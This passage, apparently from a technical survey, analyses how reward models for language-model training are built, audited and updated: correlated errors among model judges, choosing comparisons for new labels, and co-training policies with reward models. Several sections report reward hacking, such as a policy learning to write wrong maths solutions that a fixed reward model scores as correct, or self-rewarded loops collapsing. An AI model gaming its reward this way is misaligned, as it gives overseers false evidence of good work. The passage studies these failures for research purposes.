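One reply is that the reward models in these experiments were too similar. Suppose each model's score is the true reward, plus an error c that all the models share, plus an independent error with variance σ². Averaging n models reduces the variance of the independent error to σ²/n but leaves c unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on a reward close to the true one also does well on the true one, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. Once n is large, developers have to reduce c to bring the average closer to the true reward, which means finding reward models that make different mistakes.

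Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tries to do this with a panel of models from different families. Each model solves the problem itself instead of scoring answers, and the panel's most common final answer counts as correct. To test this as a training signal, Liu had a policy write eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, kept up to two per problem that matched a target answer, and fine-tuned the policy on them. The target was the policy's own most common answer, the panel's most common answer, or the true answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a harder set of 500 problems.

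| Target answer | 1.5B policy, MATH-500 | 1.5B policy, GSM8K | 7B policy, MATH-500 | 7B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Panel's majority | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, the panel's answers gave the small policy most of the benefit of true labels, while the policy's own majority answers gave much less. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the majority answers did slightly better than the panel's. Liu writes that the panel matched or beat self-agreement on every benchmark at this size, but in the reported results it scored lower on MATH-500 and on a set of graduate science questions. Chance could explain a good deal of these differences, because each result comes from a single training run. The panel's 3-point advantage with the small policy amounts to 15 problems, and on GSM8K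 the panel's answers apparently trained the 7B policy better than the true answers did.

According to Liu, the results differed between the two sizes because the stronger policy's own answers were reliable enough to learn from. But the gain at 1.5B may reflect the panel's strength as much as its independence. Two of the three panel members had 7 billion parameters, so the small policy was learning from much larger models, while the 7B policy was not. The experiment also ran for only one round, so it doesn't show what would happen if the policy's errors fed back into later training.

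This result is also difficult to apply to reward models because a preference pair has only one wrong choice, so all the judges that err choose the same answer. On an open-ended mathematics problem, models that fail usually give different wrong answers, so the correct one can win the vote.

Liu's own formula shows how much this matters. The probability that all M models agree on the same wrong answer is

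s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here p is the chance that a model solves a given problem, E is the average over problems, and s is the chance that a model that fails gives the most common wrong answer. If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four fail on 0.8% of problems. With an error correlation of 0.47, Liu's average for models from different families, all four fail on 11.4%. If s is one half, all four give the same wrong answer on only 0.7% of problems. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and all four choose it on the full 11.4%.

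The measured rates follow this pattern. Liu's four models agreed on the same wrong answer for 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, 3% of the graduate science questions, and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options. In one of the science cases, all four gave a quantity of heat per mole when the expected answer was per gram. On multiple-choice law questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

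Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on preference pairs directly. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much statistical information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For a group of ten built from five open models, ρ was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 4.9.

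Stronger judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that more accurate models make more similar errors. A group of six frontier models and five weaker open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the three strongest models (91.5% against 93.3%).

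Hossain and colleagues needed pairs with trusted labels to measure any of this, and comparing the votes alone can be misleading. In one test, they reversed the reference labels on a fifth of the pairs, choosing pairs where judges that favour an answer for its position already preferred the wrong answer. The correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the ten judges appeared equivalent to 6 independent ones, up from 3.4. But even when at least three quarters of the judges agreed, they were wrong 21% of the time.

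## Sending conflicts between policy and reward model for new labels

Trusted labels like those Hossain and colleagues used are expensive, so developers have to choose which answers get them. A common approach is to find answers on which models disagree, as Adv-RM does, but to have a person or a stronger model judge them.

### Choosing comparisons by variance

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. They fitted three reward models, each to a different random resample of the labels, and drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would label. Each model predicted the winner of every pair, and people labelled the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

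Suppose the three models estimate the chance that clip A wins at 90%, 50% and 10%. The variance is high, at 0.107, so a person would probably see this pair. If all three estimate 50%, the variance is zero. A variance of zero makes sense when the clips are equally good, because the label would be close to random. But the variance is also zero when all three models estimate 90% and are wrong.

Christiano and colleagues called this a crude substitute for the expected value of the information in a label. On some tasks, it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The timing of the labels also mattered. When they collected labels only at the start of training, a policy playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

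Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a language model at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from the current policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. An ensemble of 100 small networks attached to one reward model then predicted the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs, and they sent the pair with the highest variance in predictions for labelling. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the method chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

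With fewer than 20,000 labels, this policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels, all collected on the starting policy's answers. Part of the gain came from updating both models after every 64 prompts, since doing so did much better than the standard procedure even with randomly chosen pairs. The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which simulated human choices and also judged the final policies.

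### Comparing the reward model with the policy

A reward model can do well on ordinary test data and still misjudge the policy it is training. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, asked people to compare two policies' answers to 1,000 prompts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The paper's summary reports a 35% mismatch between people's choices and the best reward model's scores, while its detailed account reports about 40%. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between people. Removing the prompts that caused mismatches improved the trained policy but did not correct the reward model.

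Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose collecting new labels where the policy and reward model conflict. Their method, Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS), looks for answers that the reward model scores highly but the policy is unlikely to write, or the reverse. They reason that a policy trained on a reward gives more probability to answers with a higher reward, so its log-probabilities can serve as a rough second set of scores.

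For each prompt x, the method samples N answers from the policy. The conflict score of an answer y, which Liu and colleagues call PACS (Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score), is

PACS(x, y) = | (r(x, y) − μ_r) / σ_r − (log π(y | x) − μ_π) / σ_π |

Here μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over the N answers, and μ_π and σ_π are the same for the log-probabilities. A second measure compares the two rankings of the answers as a whole:

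K(x) = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

C is the number of pairs of answers that both models put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Liu and colleagues call K the Kendall-tau distance, but it is really a correlation: 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Here is an invented example with four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Log-probability | Standardised reward | Standardised log-probability | PACS |
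|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −100 | +1.34 | −1.34 | 2.68 |
| B | 5 | −60 | +0.45 | +0.45 | 0 |
| C | 3 | −80 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −40 | −1.34 | +1.34 | 2.68 |

The models agree only on the order of B and C, so K = (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67. The average PACS is 1.34.

SHF-CAS selects a prompt if K is below one threshold and the average PACS is above another. It sends all the prompt's answers for labelling, including those without conflict, such as B and C. If the selected answers exceed the labelling budget, it prioritises those from the prompts with the highest average PACS. Developers fine-tune the reward model on the new labels and train the policy against it with PPO. They can then repeat the process with the updated models until the budget runs out or no prompt meets both conditions.

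The two thresholds largely measure the same thing. The average squared difference between two sets of standardised scores is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. So the average PACS can exceed 1.6, the highest threshold in the experiments, only if ρ is below −0.28.

Length may cause false conflicts. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, and the formula doesn't correct for this. Answer A's might be low only because it is the longest of the four answers, and the reward model might be right to prefer it.

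### Results on safety and helpfulness

Liu and colleagues deliberately trained both models on incomplete data. For safety, they used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 82,000 comparisons covering 19 categories of harm. The policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, learned from seven categories, and the reward model, with 1 billion, learned from eight, with one category in common. For helpfulness, each model learned from 30% of Anthropic's comparisons, with a small overlap between the two subsets.

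The method's "human" labels came from other models. One set came from larger reward models, a different one for each task, and another from GPT-4o. The table gives the final policy's average score under the larger reward model, after one iteration with eight answers per prompt. The random baseline labels the same number of answers as SHF-CAS at that threshold.

| Task and PACS threshold | Random, reward-model labels | SHF-CAS, reward-model labels | Random, GPT-4o labels | SHF-CAS, GPT-4o labels |
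|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is safer), 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 | 2.04 | 1.31 |
| Safety, 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 1.21 |
| Safety, 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 | −1.46 | −3.53 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better), 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 2.35 |
| Helpfulness, 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 2.18 |
| Helpfulness, 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 | 1.06 | 3.31 |

PPO with the original reward model scored 3.92 on safety and −2.32 on helpfulness. RSO, which filters the policy's answers by the original reward model's scores, reached 2.84 and −1.02. SHF-CAS did better than both, and better than random selection in all twelve comparisons. The larger reward models also graded the results, which could favour policies trained on their labels, but GPT-4o's labels led to similar gains.

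Liu and colleagues also argue that the method uses labels efficiently, because a higher threshold selects fewer answers but gives better results. This is less convincing, because the random baseline also improves with the threshold. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.6 improved the safety score by 4.50 points for SHF-CAS and 2.93 for the random baseline. Fewer random labels shouldn't make a policy safer, so either something else changed or the results vary a lot between runs. The experiments also had no cap on labels, and the results are listed by threshold, so it is unclear how many labels each gain required.

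Less conflict didn't mean a better policy either. With reward-model labels, the final safety policy at a threshold of 1.4 had an average PACS of 0.0003 against the larger reward model, but it was much less safe than the policy at 1.6, whose PACS was 0.16. K was only 0.0019 at 1.4, which is strange because a PACS near zero means the two sets of scores almost coincide, so K should be close to 1. The policy may have written nearly the same answer every time, which would have left nothing to rank.

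### Does conflict mean "shared ignorance"?

Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts often reveal "shared ignorance", which they define as a deficiency in either or both models. The term is misleading because if two models rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, and one answer is better, then one of the models has ranked them correctly.

The paper's examples fit this. In one, the policy readily wrote advice on manipulating trafficking victims, and the reward model correctly gave it a low score. In another, the reward model gave a high score to instructions for secretly dumping toxic chemicals, which the policy was relatively unlikely to write. The policy's low probability was appropriate but may have been luck, because neither model had trained on that category of harm. As with disagreements between two reward models, only an outside label can show which model is wrong.

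The models are still more likely to conflict on topics they know little about. Suppose 20% of pairs concern unfamiliar topics, on which each model is right half the time, and each is right 90% of the time on the rest. If their errors are independent, the models conflict on about 24% of all pairs, and unfamiliar topics make up 41% of those conflicts, twice their share of the data. Labelling every conflict would expose about two thirds of the reward model's errors. It would miss the other third because the policy makes the same errors, and it would miss more if the models' errors were positively correlated.

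SHF-CAS treats agreement between the policy and the reward model as low-risk on the grounds that the starting policy is strong. In the safety experiment, however, the two models had between them been trained on only 14 of the 19 harm categories. In the other five, their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is safe.

Repeating the process creates another problem, because policy training removes conflicts even when the reward model is wrong. Suppose the policy is 2.7 times as likely to write a good answer as a bad one, but the reward model scores the bad one 0.5 points higher. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy after training is about 55 times as likely to write the bad answer. The two models now agree, so if SHF-CAS missed the pair in the first round, there is no longer a conflict that would lead it to send the pair for labelling. Comparing later reward models with the original policy would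 avoid this, but the published algorithm replaces the policy after each iteration.

### Labels that are useful to the current policy

A label that corrects the reward model may do little to improve the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using simulations where an agent learns from a store of its past behaviour. In a simple navigation task, clips chosen because reward models disagreed about them often showed places that the current policy no longer visited. Labelling these clips could improve the reward model overall without helping the policy with its current behaviour.

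The proposed method chooses comparisons at random from the agent's most recent behaviour, usually the last ten stored trajectories. On nine walking and object-handling tasks, it generally learned faster than two methods that chose comparisons by disagreement. It also changes how the policy reuses old experience and draws extra training examples from each label, but tests of the separate parts suggest that choosing recent behaviour helped by itself. Taking even 20% of the comparisons from the full history made results worse. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when human labellers make mistakes.

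A reward model that is accurate only near the current policy can soon become outdated. On some of the harder tasks, Hu and colleagues' agents stopped improving after labeling stopped.

Hu and colleagues point out that methods that take their comparisons from the current policy don't have this problem. The DeepMind method is one of these, since it samples new answers for every batch. SHF-CAS is more exposed because it labels answers produced before the policy's next stage of training, which may lead to quite different answers.

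*Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces UGDA, a method that trains a policy against the average score of three reward models and saves the answers the policy writes during training. It then keeps the half of these answers on which the reward models' scores vary most, and from that half, the half with the most influence on policy training.

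The influence measure starts from an approximation. If a model takes one training step on example z, with learning rate η, its loss on another example z′ changes by about

−η × [∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)]

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also helps with z′. UGDA sums a normalised version of this similarity over training. For z′, Sun and colleagues used human-preferred answers from the helpfulness and harmlessness test sets. They also evaluated the final policies on helpfulness and harmlessness, so this choice may have given UGDA an unfair advantage.

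GPT-4 then rates each selected answer from 1 to 5. Its ratings matched those of human raters on 84% to 90% of answers, depending on the rating. UGDA puts the ratings on each reward model's scale by converting them to percentiles of that model's existing scores, so a 3 becomes roughly the score at the 60th percentile. It then trains the reward models to predict these new scores and trains a new policy against the updated models.

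The main comparison is with reward models retrained on a random quarter of the answers, also rated by GPT-4. When the reward models had 2 billion parameters, a larger reward model scored UGDA's policy at 0.83 on helpfulness, against 0.69 for the policy from the random quarter, and at 0.80 on harmlessness, against 0.61. Dropping either filter lowered the scores. But the results were sensitive to how much each filter kept. In one set of nine combinations, harmlessness ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, a much wider gap than UGDA's lead, so the advantage may depend on careful tuning.

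### Which pairs are worth labelling?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules more directly. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote answers, and each rule selected a pair. A language model rated the answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting pairs to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy's gain is averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model's gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

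| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain winner (InfoMax) | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Highest and lowest rated (MaxMin) | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair was clearly worse for the policy than choosing at random. It was slightly better for the reward model, but the difference of 0.019 is just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant.

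Among rules that select only two answers for judging, the two best, DRTS and DeltaUCB, favour pairs with a large difference in quality while allowing for uncertainty. DRTS draws a score for each answer from the likely range predicted by an ensemble of reward models, then pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. DeltaUCB chooses the pair in which one answer would have the highest chance of beating the other on the most favourable estimate of both. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset, and they seemed to benefit more from variety.

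A large gap isn't enough by itself. A fixed rule that always preferred a 32-billion-parameter model's answer to a 0.6-billion-parameter model's needed no labels. It produced the best policy (a gain of 0.137) but by far the worst reward model (a gain of 0.100).

These results seem to conflict with those of Asghari and colleagues, who labelled the most uncertain pairs and got a much better policy. But their procedure also trains the policy on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16. The uncertain pairs are mainly used to correct the reward model, and the policy also gets pairs with a clear difference in quality. With DPO, the policy learns only from the labelled pairs, and an uncertain pair often contains two answers of similar quality. This probably explains some of the difference, although Asghari and colleagues also took their answers from the current policy,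 while Melikidze and colleagues took theirs from a fixed pool of other models.

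## Updating the policy and the reward model together without new human labels

SHF-CAS and UGDA still need a person or a stronger model to judge the answers they select. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 retrain the reward model on the policy's latest answers without such judgements. They get labels from cheaper sources, such as the order in which two versions of the policy appeared, a program that checks mathematics, the final result of a task, or the reward model's own scores. The source of the labels mostly determines how far developers can trust the loop.

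### Treating the newer answer as the better one

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that a policy's answers are better after an update than before it. They split UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts into three parts. For each prompt in the first part, the policy (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) writes five answers, and a reward model of the same size scores them. The preferred answer is the shortest one with an above-average score, the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one, and they train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

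The old policy and the updated policy both answer each prompt in the second part, and the reward model trains with the Bradley–Terry loss to score the updated policy's answer higher. The new reward model then scores the answers for a second policy update on the third part.

Shi and colleagues compare this to expectation–maximisation, a statistical method for data that is partly hidden. Suppose a researcher has the heights of a thousand adults but not their sex, and wants the average height of each sex. The researcher makes rough guesses at the two averages, uses them to estimate how likely each person is to be male or female (the E-step), recalculates the averages from those estimates (the M-step), and repeats both steps. No round can make the model fit the recorded heights worse. In Mutual-Taught, the ideal distribution of answers is hidden. The policy update is the E-step, because it moves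 the policy towards that ideal, and the reward model update is the M-step.

Nothing in this procedure corresponds to the recorded heights. In expectation–maximisation, the data stay fixed and every round has to fit them, whereas here the two models produce all the new data. Shi and colleagues offer a proof that the procedure converges, but it assumes that the labels are unbiased, which is in doubt. According to the proof, the reward model's average score will rise, but adding 10 to every score would also raise it without improving the policy.

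It is also unclear what the reward model can learn from these labels. If the pairs are independent draws from the two policies, the scores that fit "new beats old" best are, up to a constant for each prompt,

r_new(x, y) = log [π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]

An ideally trained policy satisfies π_new = π_old × exp(r_old/β) / Z, as in the formula given earlier. Substituting this gives

r_new(x, y) = r_old(x, y)/β − log Z

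The new reward model therefore ranks the answers to any prompt exactly as the old one did, including the ones it ranked wrongly. If a mistaken bonus raises the share of answers with some trait from 20% to 40%, only the new answer has the trait in 32% of pairs, and only the old answer has it in 12%. Since the new answer is treated as the winner, the winner has the trait in 73% of the pairs where only one answer has it, whether or not people like the trait.

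Real training is far from this ideal, so some improvement is possible. Picking the shortest good answer adds a preference that the reward model may lack, and a large reward model may generalise from the pairs instead of fitting them exactly.

### Safeguards and results

To guard against bad updates, Mutual-Taught saves the policy every 50 training steps and compares each saved version with the previous policy on 2,000 validation prompts, using the current reward model as judge. The version with the highest win rate becomes the new policy, but if no version reaches 60%, training stops and the previous policy is kept.

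A filter then removes pairs in which the current reward model scores the older answer above the new one by more than one standard deviation of its scores. If the standard deviation is 2, the filter keeps a pair that scores 4 for the new answer and 5 for the old one, but removes a pair that scores 2 and 6. Training on the labels therefore goes against the reward model's ranking only when the two scores are close.

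Each reward model update also starts from the original reward model, to avoid overfitting to prompts it has already seen. The policy normally continues from its last version. But when Shi and colleagues ran a second round on the same prompts, they restarted both models from the originals and used the trained versions only to generate data. Both models improved further. Restarting discards the weights from a bad update, although the update's errors can still return through the generated data.

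On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with reference answers and the score is adjusted for length, Mutual-Taught raised the policy's win rate from 23.1% to 38.4% after one update and 54.1% after two. Iterated DPO with a fixed reward model reached 33.6%, 43.4% and, after a third update, 47.2%. Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead after the first update, before the reward model had changed, so some of its lead must come from something other than retraining it, probably from choosing the best saved version. The lead grew to 10.7 points after the second update, which is better evidence that retraining the reward model helps.

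The reward model's average on RewardBench rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Essentially all of the gain came from the Reasoning category, which rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while the changes in the other three categories canceled out. The improvement also carried over to another policy, Mistral-7B, which reached 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 after training against the final reward model, compared with 42.0% against the original.

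Shi and colleagues tested which data the reward model needs. The full method mixes the new-against-old pairs with "self-training" pairs, which are answers from the first policy update, labeled by the original reward model. With self-training pairs alone, the policy lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, while the reward model's accuracy hardly changed. With new-against-old pairs alone, the policy lost less, but the reward model became slightly less accurate. They argue that the self-training pairs keep the reward model from losing what it had learned, and the new-against-old pairs keep it up to date with the policy. This fits the results, but the self-training pairs also preserve any errors in the original reward model.

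### When an update makes the answers worse

If a policy update makes the answers worse, Mutual-Taught's labels are mostly wrong, and the reward model trains to prefer the worse answers. Shi and colleagues came close to this when they divided the policy's training prompts into four smaller updates:

| Policy update | New policy's win rate, judged by the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
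| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The fourth update lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.6 points, yet the reward model still preferred the new answers more than half the time. Only the 60% threshold stopped the loop. A threshold of 55% would have let the update through, and the filter would have helped little because it relies on the same reward model. Shi and colleagues chose 60% with the first update's 63.5% in mind and show it working in only one case, so it is hard to know how well it would work elsewhere.

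A minimum win rate can detect a policy that has stopped improving, but a policy that exploits the reward model will usually have a high win rate, as version 12 of Meta's character model did. The second and third updates in the table would be suspicious under the 65% ceiling that Meta's researchers set afterwards, although both improved the policy according to GPT-4. That ceiling was set for a social chat product with its own reward models, so it may not apply to Mutual-Taught.

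Mathematics may be a case where wrong labels went undetected. The trained policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to 70.7%, so its newer answers were worse on average, although the training labels assumed they were better. Accuracy fell slightly further, to 69.7%, under iterated DPO with a fixed reward model, so retraining the reward model neither caused the problem nor corrected it.

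### Good examples that a checker confirms

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems with known answers as a standard that neither the policy nor the reward model can change. The reward model takes the problem, the known answer and the policy's solution as input and estimates whether the solution is correct. A rule-based program called Math-Verify also extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known one.

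Math-Verify is strict. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 549 of which were correct, it accepted 360, and 345 of those (96%) were correct. It missed 37% of the correct solutions, often because of unusual formatting. The solutions it accepts are therefore good positive examples for the reward model, but a policy trained on its rewards would often get no credit for correct solutions.

At each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions to a problem. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. Cooper then randomly picks one solution that Math-Verify accepts. An assistant model rewrites it into a wrong solution of similar length, and Math-Verify checks that the new answer doesn't match the known one. The two solutions form a preference pair, and the reward model trains on it with the Bradley–Terry loss.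 The reward model skips problems that have no valid pair.

Hong and colleagues compared this with a fixed reward model and with Math-Verify as the only source of reward. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
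| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper's printed Qwen averages of 54.93% without training and 38.91% with the fixed reward model don't match its individual benchmark scores, so both averages are recalculated here from those scores. The recalculated averages show a worse collapse than the paper's text suggests.

With the fixed reward model, the policy improved at first. Around step 120, its reward jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while its accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from 58% to below 52%. The policy had learned to produce wrong solutions that the reward model scored as correct, even though the reward model had the right answer in its input. Hong and colleagues don't show what those solutions looked like. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

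The reward model's accuracy on an ordinary test set stayed at about 89.7% throughout Cooper's training. As with Adv-RM, accuracy on such a test set is a poor measure of how easily a policy can exploit a reward model.

Hong and colleagues conclude that updating the reward model prevents exploitation. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the updates from that of the checker, Math-Verify, because no run updated the reward model without it. Math-Verify alone scored only half a percentage point below Cooper for both policies, so most of the benefit over a fixed reward model may come from having a reliable checker.

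Cooper's pairs also leave out the policy's own wrong solutions. The good solution in each pair comes from the current policy, and the bad one comes from the assistant, which in these experiments was a copy of the policy from before training. Suppose the policy starts ending every solution with "this matches the reference answer". If the assistant copies the phrase into its wrong version, the pair teaches the reward model nothing about the phrase. If the assistant leaves it out, the phrase appears only in the good solution, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The policy's own wrong solutions would give the reward model examples of the phrase in bad answers.

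### Final outcomes and the reward model's own scores

A checker can also judge the end of a long task instead of a single answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train agents to operate a computer, play text-based games and write code. In the first two settings, each attempt ends in success (+1) or failure (−1), which an evaluation script or the game determines. The reward model judges each step of the attempt three times, giving +1 or −1 each time, and the step's reward is

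R = outcome + average of the three judgements

The policy trains on R, and the reward model receives a reward of R × S for each judgement S. If an attempt fails and the judgements of one step are +1, +1 and −1, then R = −1 + 1/3 = −0.67. The reward is +0.67 for the judgement of −1 and −0.67 for each of the other two. When the outcome and the average judgement have equal weight, R can never have the opposite sign to the outcome. If the judgements counted four times as much, R would be +0.33, and the reward model would be trained to agree with its own majority judgement even though the attempt failed. In the text game, this heavier weight lowered the reward model's accuracy at predicting outcomes from 62.4% to 60.2%, but raised its agreement with a stronger model about individual steps from 55.5% to 57.4%.

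RLAnything compares the three judgements of a step with one another to decide which to reinforce, so it learns nothing when all three agree. If a harmful step is judged good all three times, the failure of the attempt won't correct the error.

Updating the reward model raised the policy's success rate from 51.1% to 55.6% in the text game and from 48.3% to 49.6% on computer tasks. Also adjusting task difficulty raised the rates to 60.2% and 52.1%. A policy trained only on the updated reward model's judgements did better than one trained only on outcomes. However, the reward model had already learned from outcomes, so its judgements were not independent of them.

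*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAVE, a method that uses no checker. SAVE adds a component to the reward model that predicts its average score for the policy's answers to a given prompt. It treats answers as good or bad depending on whether they score above or below this prediction, and trains the reward model to move the two groups' scores further apart. Early in training, SAVE ignores answers within about 1.1 points of the prediction. This margin then shrinks, and from halfway through training SAVE uses every answer.

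The prediction helps SAVE avoid treating one of two equivalent answers as worse. When asked for a passage's topic, one policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which the reward model scored 7.47 and 7.72. A method that pairs the highest score with the lowest could treat the first answer as worse, but SAVE puts both in the good group because both scores are above its prediction of 5.38.

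With its better policy, SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave 76.1%. More training on existing preference data gave 76.4%, so SAVE's advantage over reusing old labels was under one point. A new policy trained against the improved reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 51.7% for one trained against the original.

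The prediction, which the paper calls an "anchor", is only an estimate of the reward model's own scores. If the reward model wrongly gives a confident but false answer 7 points when the predicted average is 5, SAVE counts the answer as good and pushes its score up. The paper argues mathematically that policy training finds answers on which the reward model is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show that the reward model will then label them correctly.

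### Shared shortcuts

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey such methods, which they call "evaluator–policy co-evolution", in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They see updating the reward model as a remedy for outdated training data, but warn that without external grounding the two models can settle on "shared shortcuts". If both come to treat a confident tone as a sign of quality, for example, their agreement looks like success, and each round of training strengthens it. They recommend using outside preference data, or adversarial training that makes the reward model harder for the policy to exploit. Adversarial training also needs some external grounding to determine which answers are exploits.

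The survey's main evidence for this warning is *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model to be both the policy and the reward model. That model judged answers much less accurately when its training included no preference data (62% on RewardBench, against about 85% with it). This result falls short of showing that two separate models will collapse.

Of the four systems, Cooper has the strongest external check, since a false solution can't become a positive example unless Math-Verify makes a mistake. The check covers only the final answer, so a bias toward padded or badly reasoned solutions could persist if the policy and reward model share it. RLAnything has an external check wherever a script or game can determine success, except where the reward model's judgements are unanimous. SAVE has no such check, and Mutual-Taught has only its preference for short answers. Restarting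 from the original reward model limits how far the loop can drift, but it ties the loop to that model's judgements, including its mistakes.

Both unanchored systems still improved on outside benchmarks, so a missing anchor doesn't cause immediate failure. But Mutual-Taught's main experiment had only two policy updates, and SAVE ran for only 320 training steps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, describes a run in which a policy earned reward for matching its own majority answer. The reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In the broadest study the review covers, every reward that came from the policy itself had failed by roughly 1,000 steps.

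Using two different models may delay this. In *Co-RL* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model supplied each other's rewards on mathematics problems, and both scored about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than when rewarded by their own majority answers. This is encouraging, but as with Liu's panel, models probably share errors less often on open-ended mathematics problems than in judgements of style or helpfulness.

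In a self-evaluation experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the policy's accuracy collapsed late in training, but giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the prompts as an anchor prevented this. The choice of which problems to label can also matter. *Checking the Checkers* also cites a study in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. Mutual-Taught already compares its old and new policies on 2,000 validation prompts, so asking people to judge a few hundred of those comparisons would directly test the assumption that the newer answers are better.

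## One model as both policy and judge

Mutual-Taught and SAVE don't need an outside judge, but they keep the policy and the reward model separate, so developers can compare the two. In a self-rewarding loop, a single language model answers a prompt, scores its own answers and trains on the result. There is no second model whose scores could differ, and every update to the policy also changes the judge.

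### Answering, scoring and training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues ran this loop with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as human annotators had, so the judge began with some human guidance.

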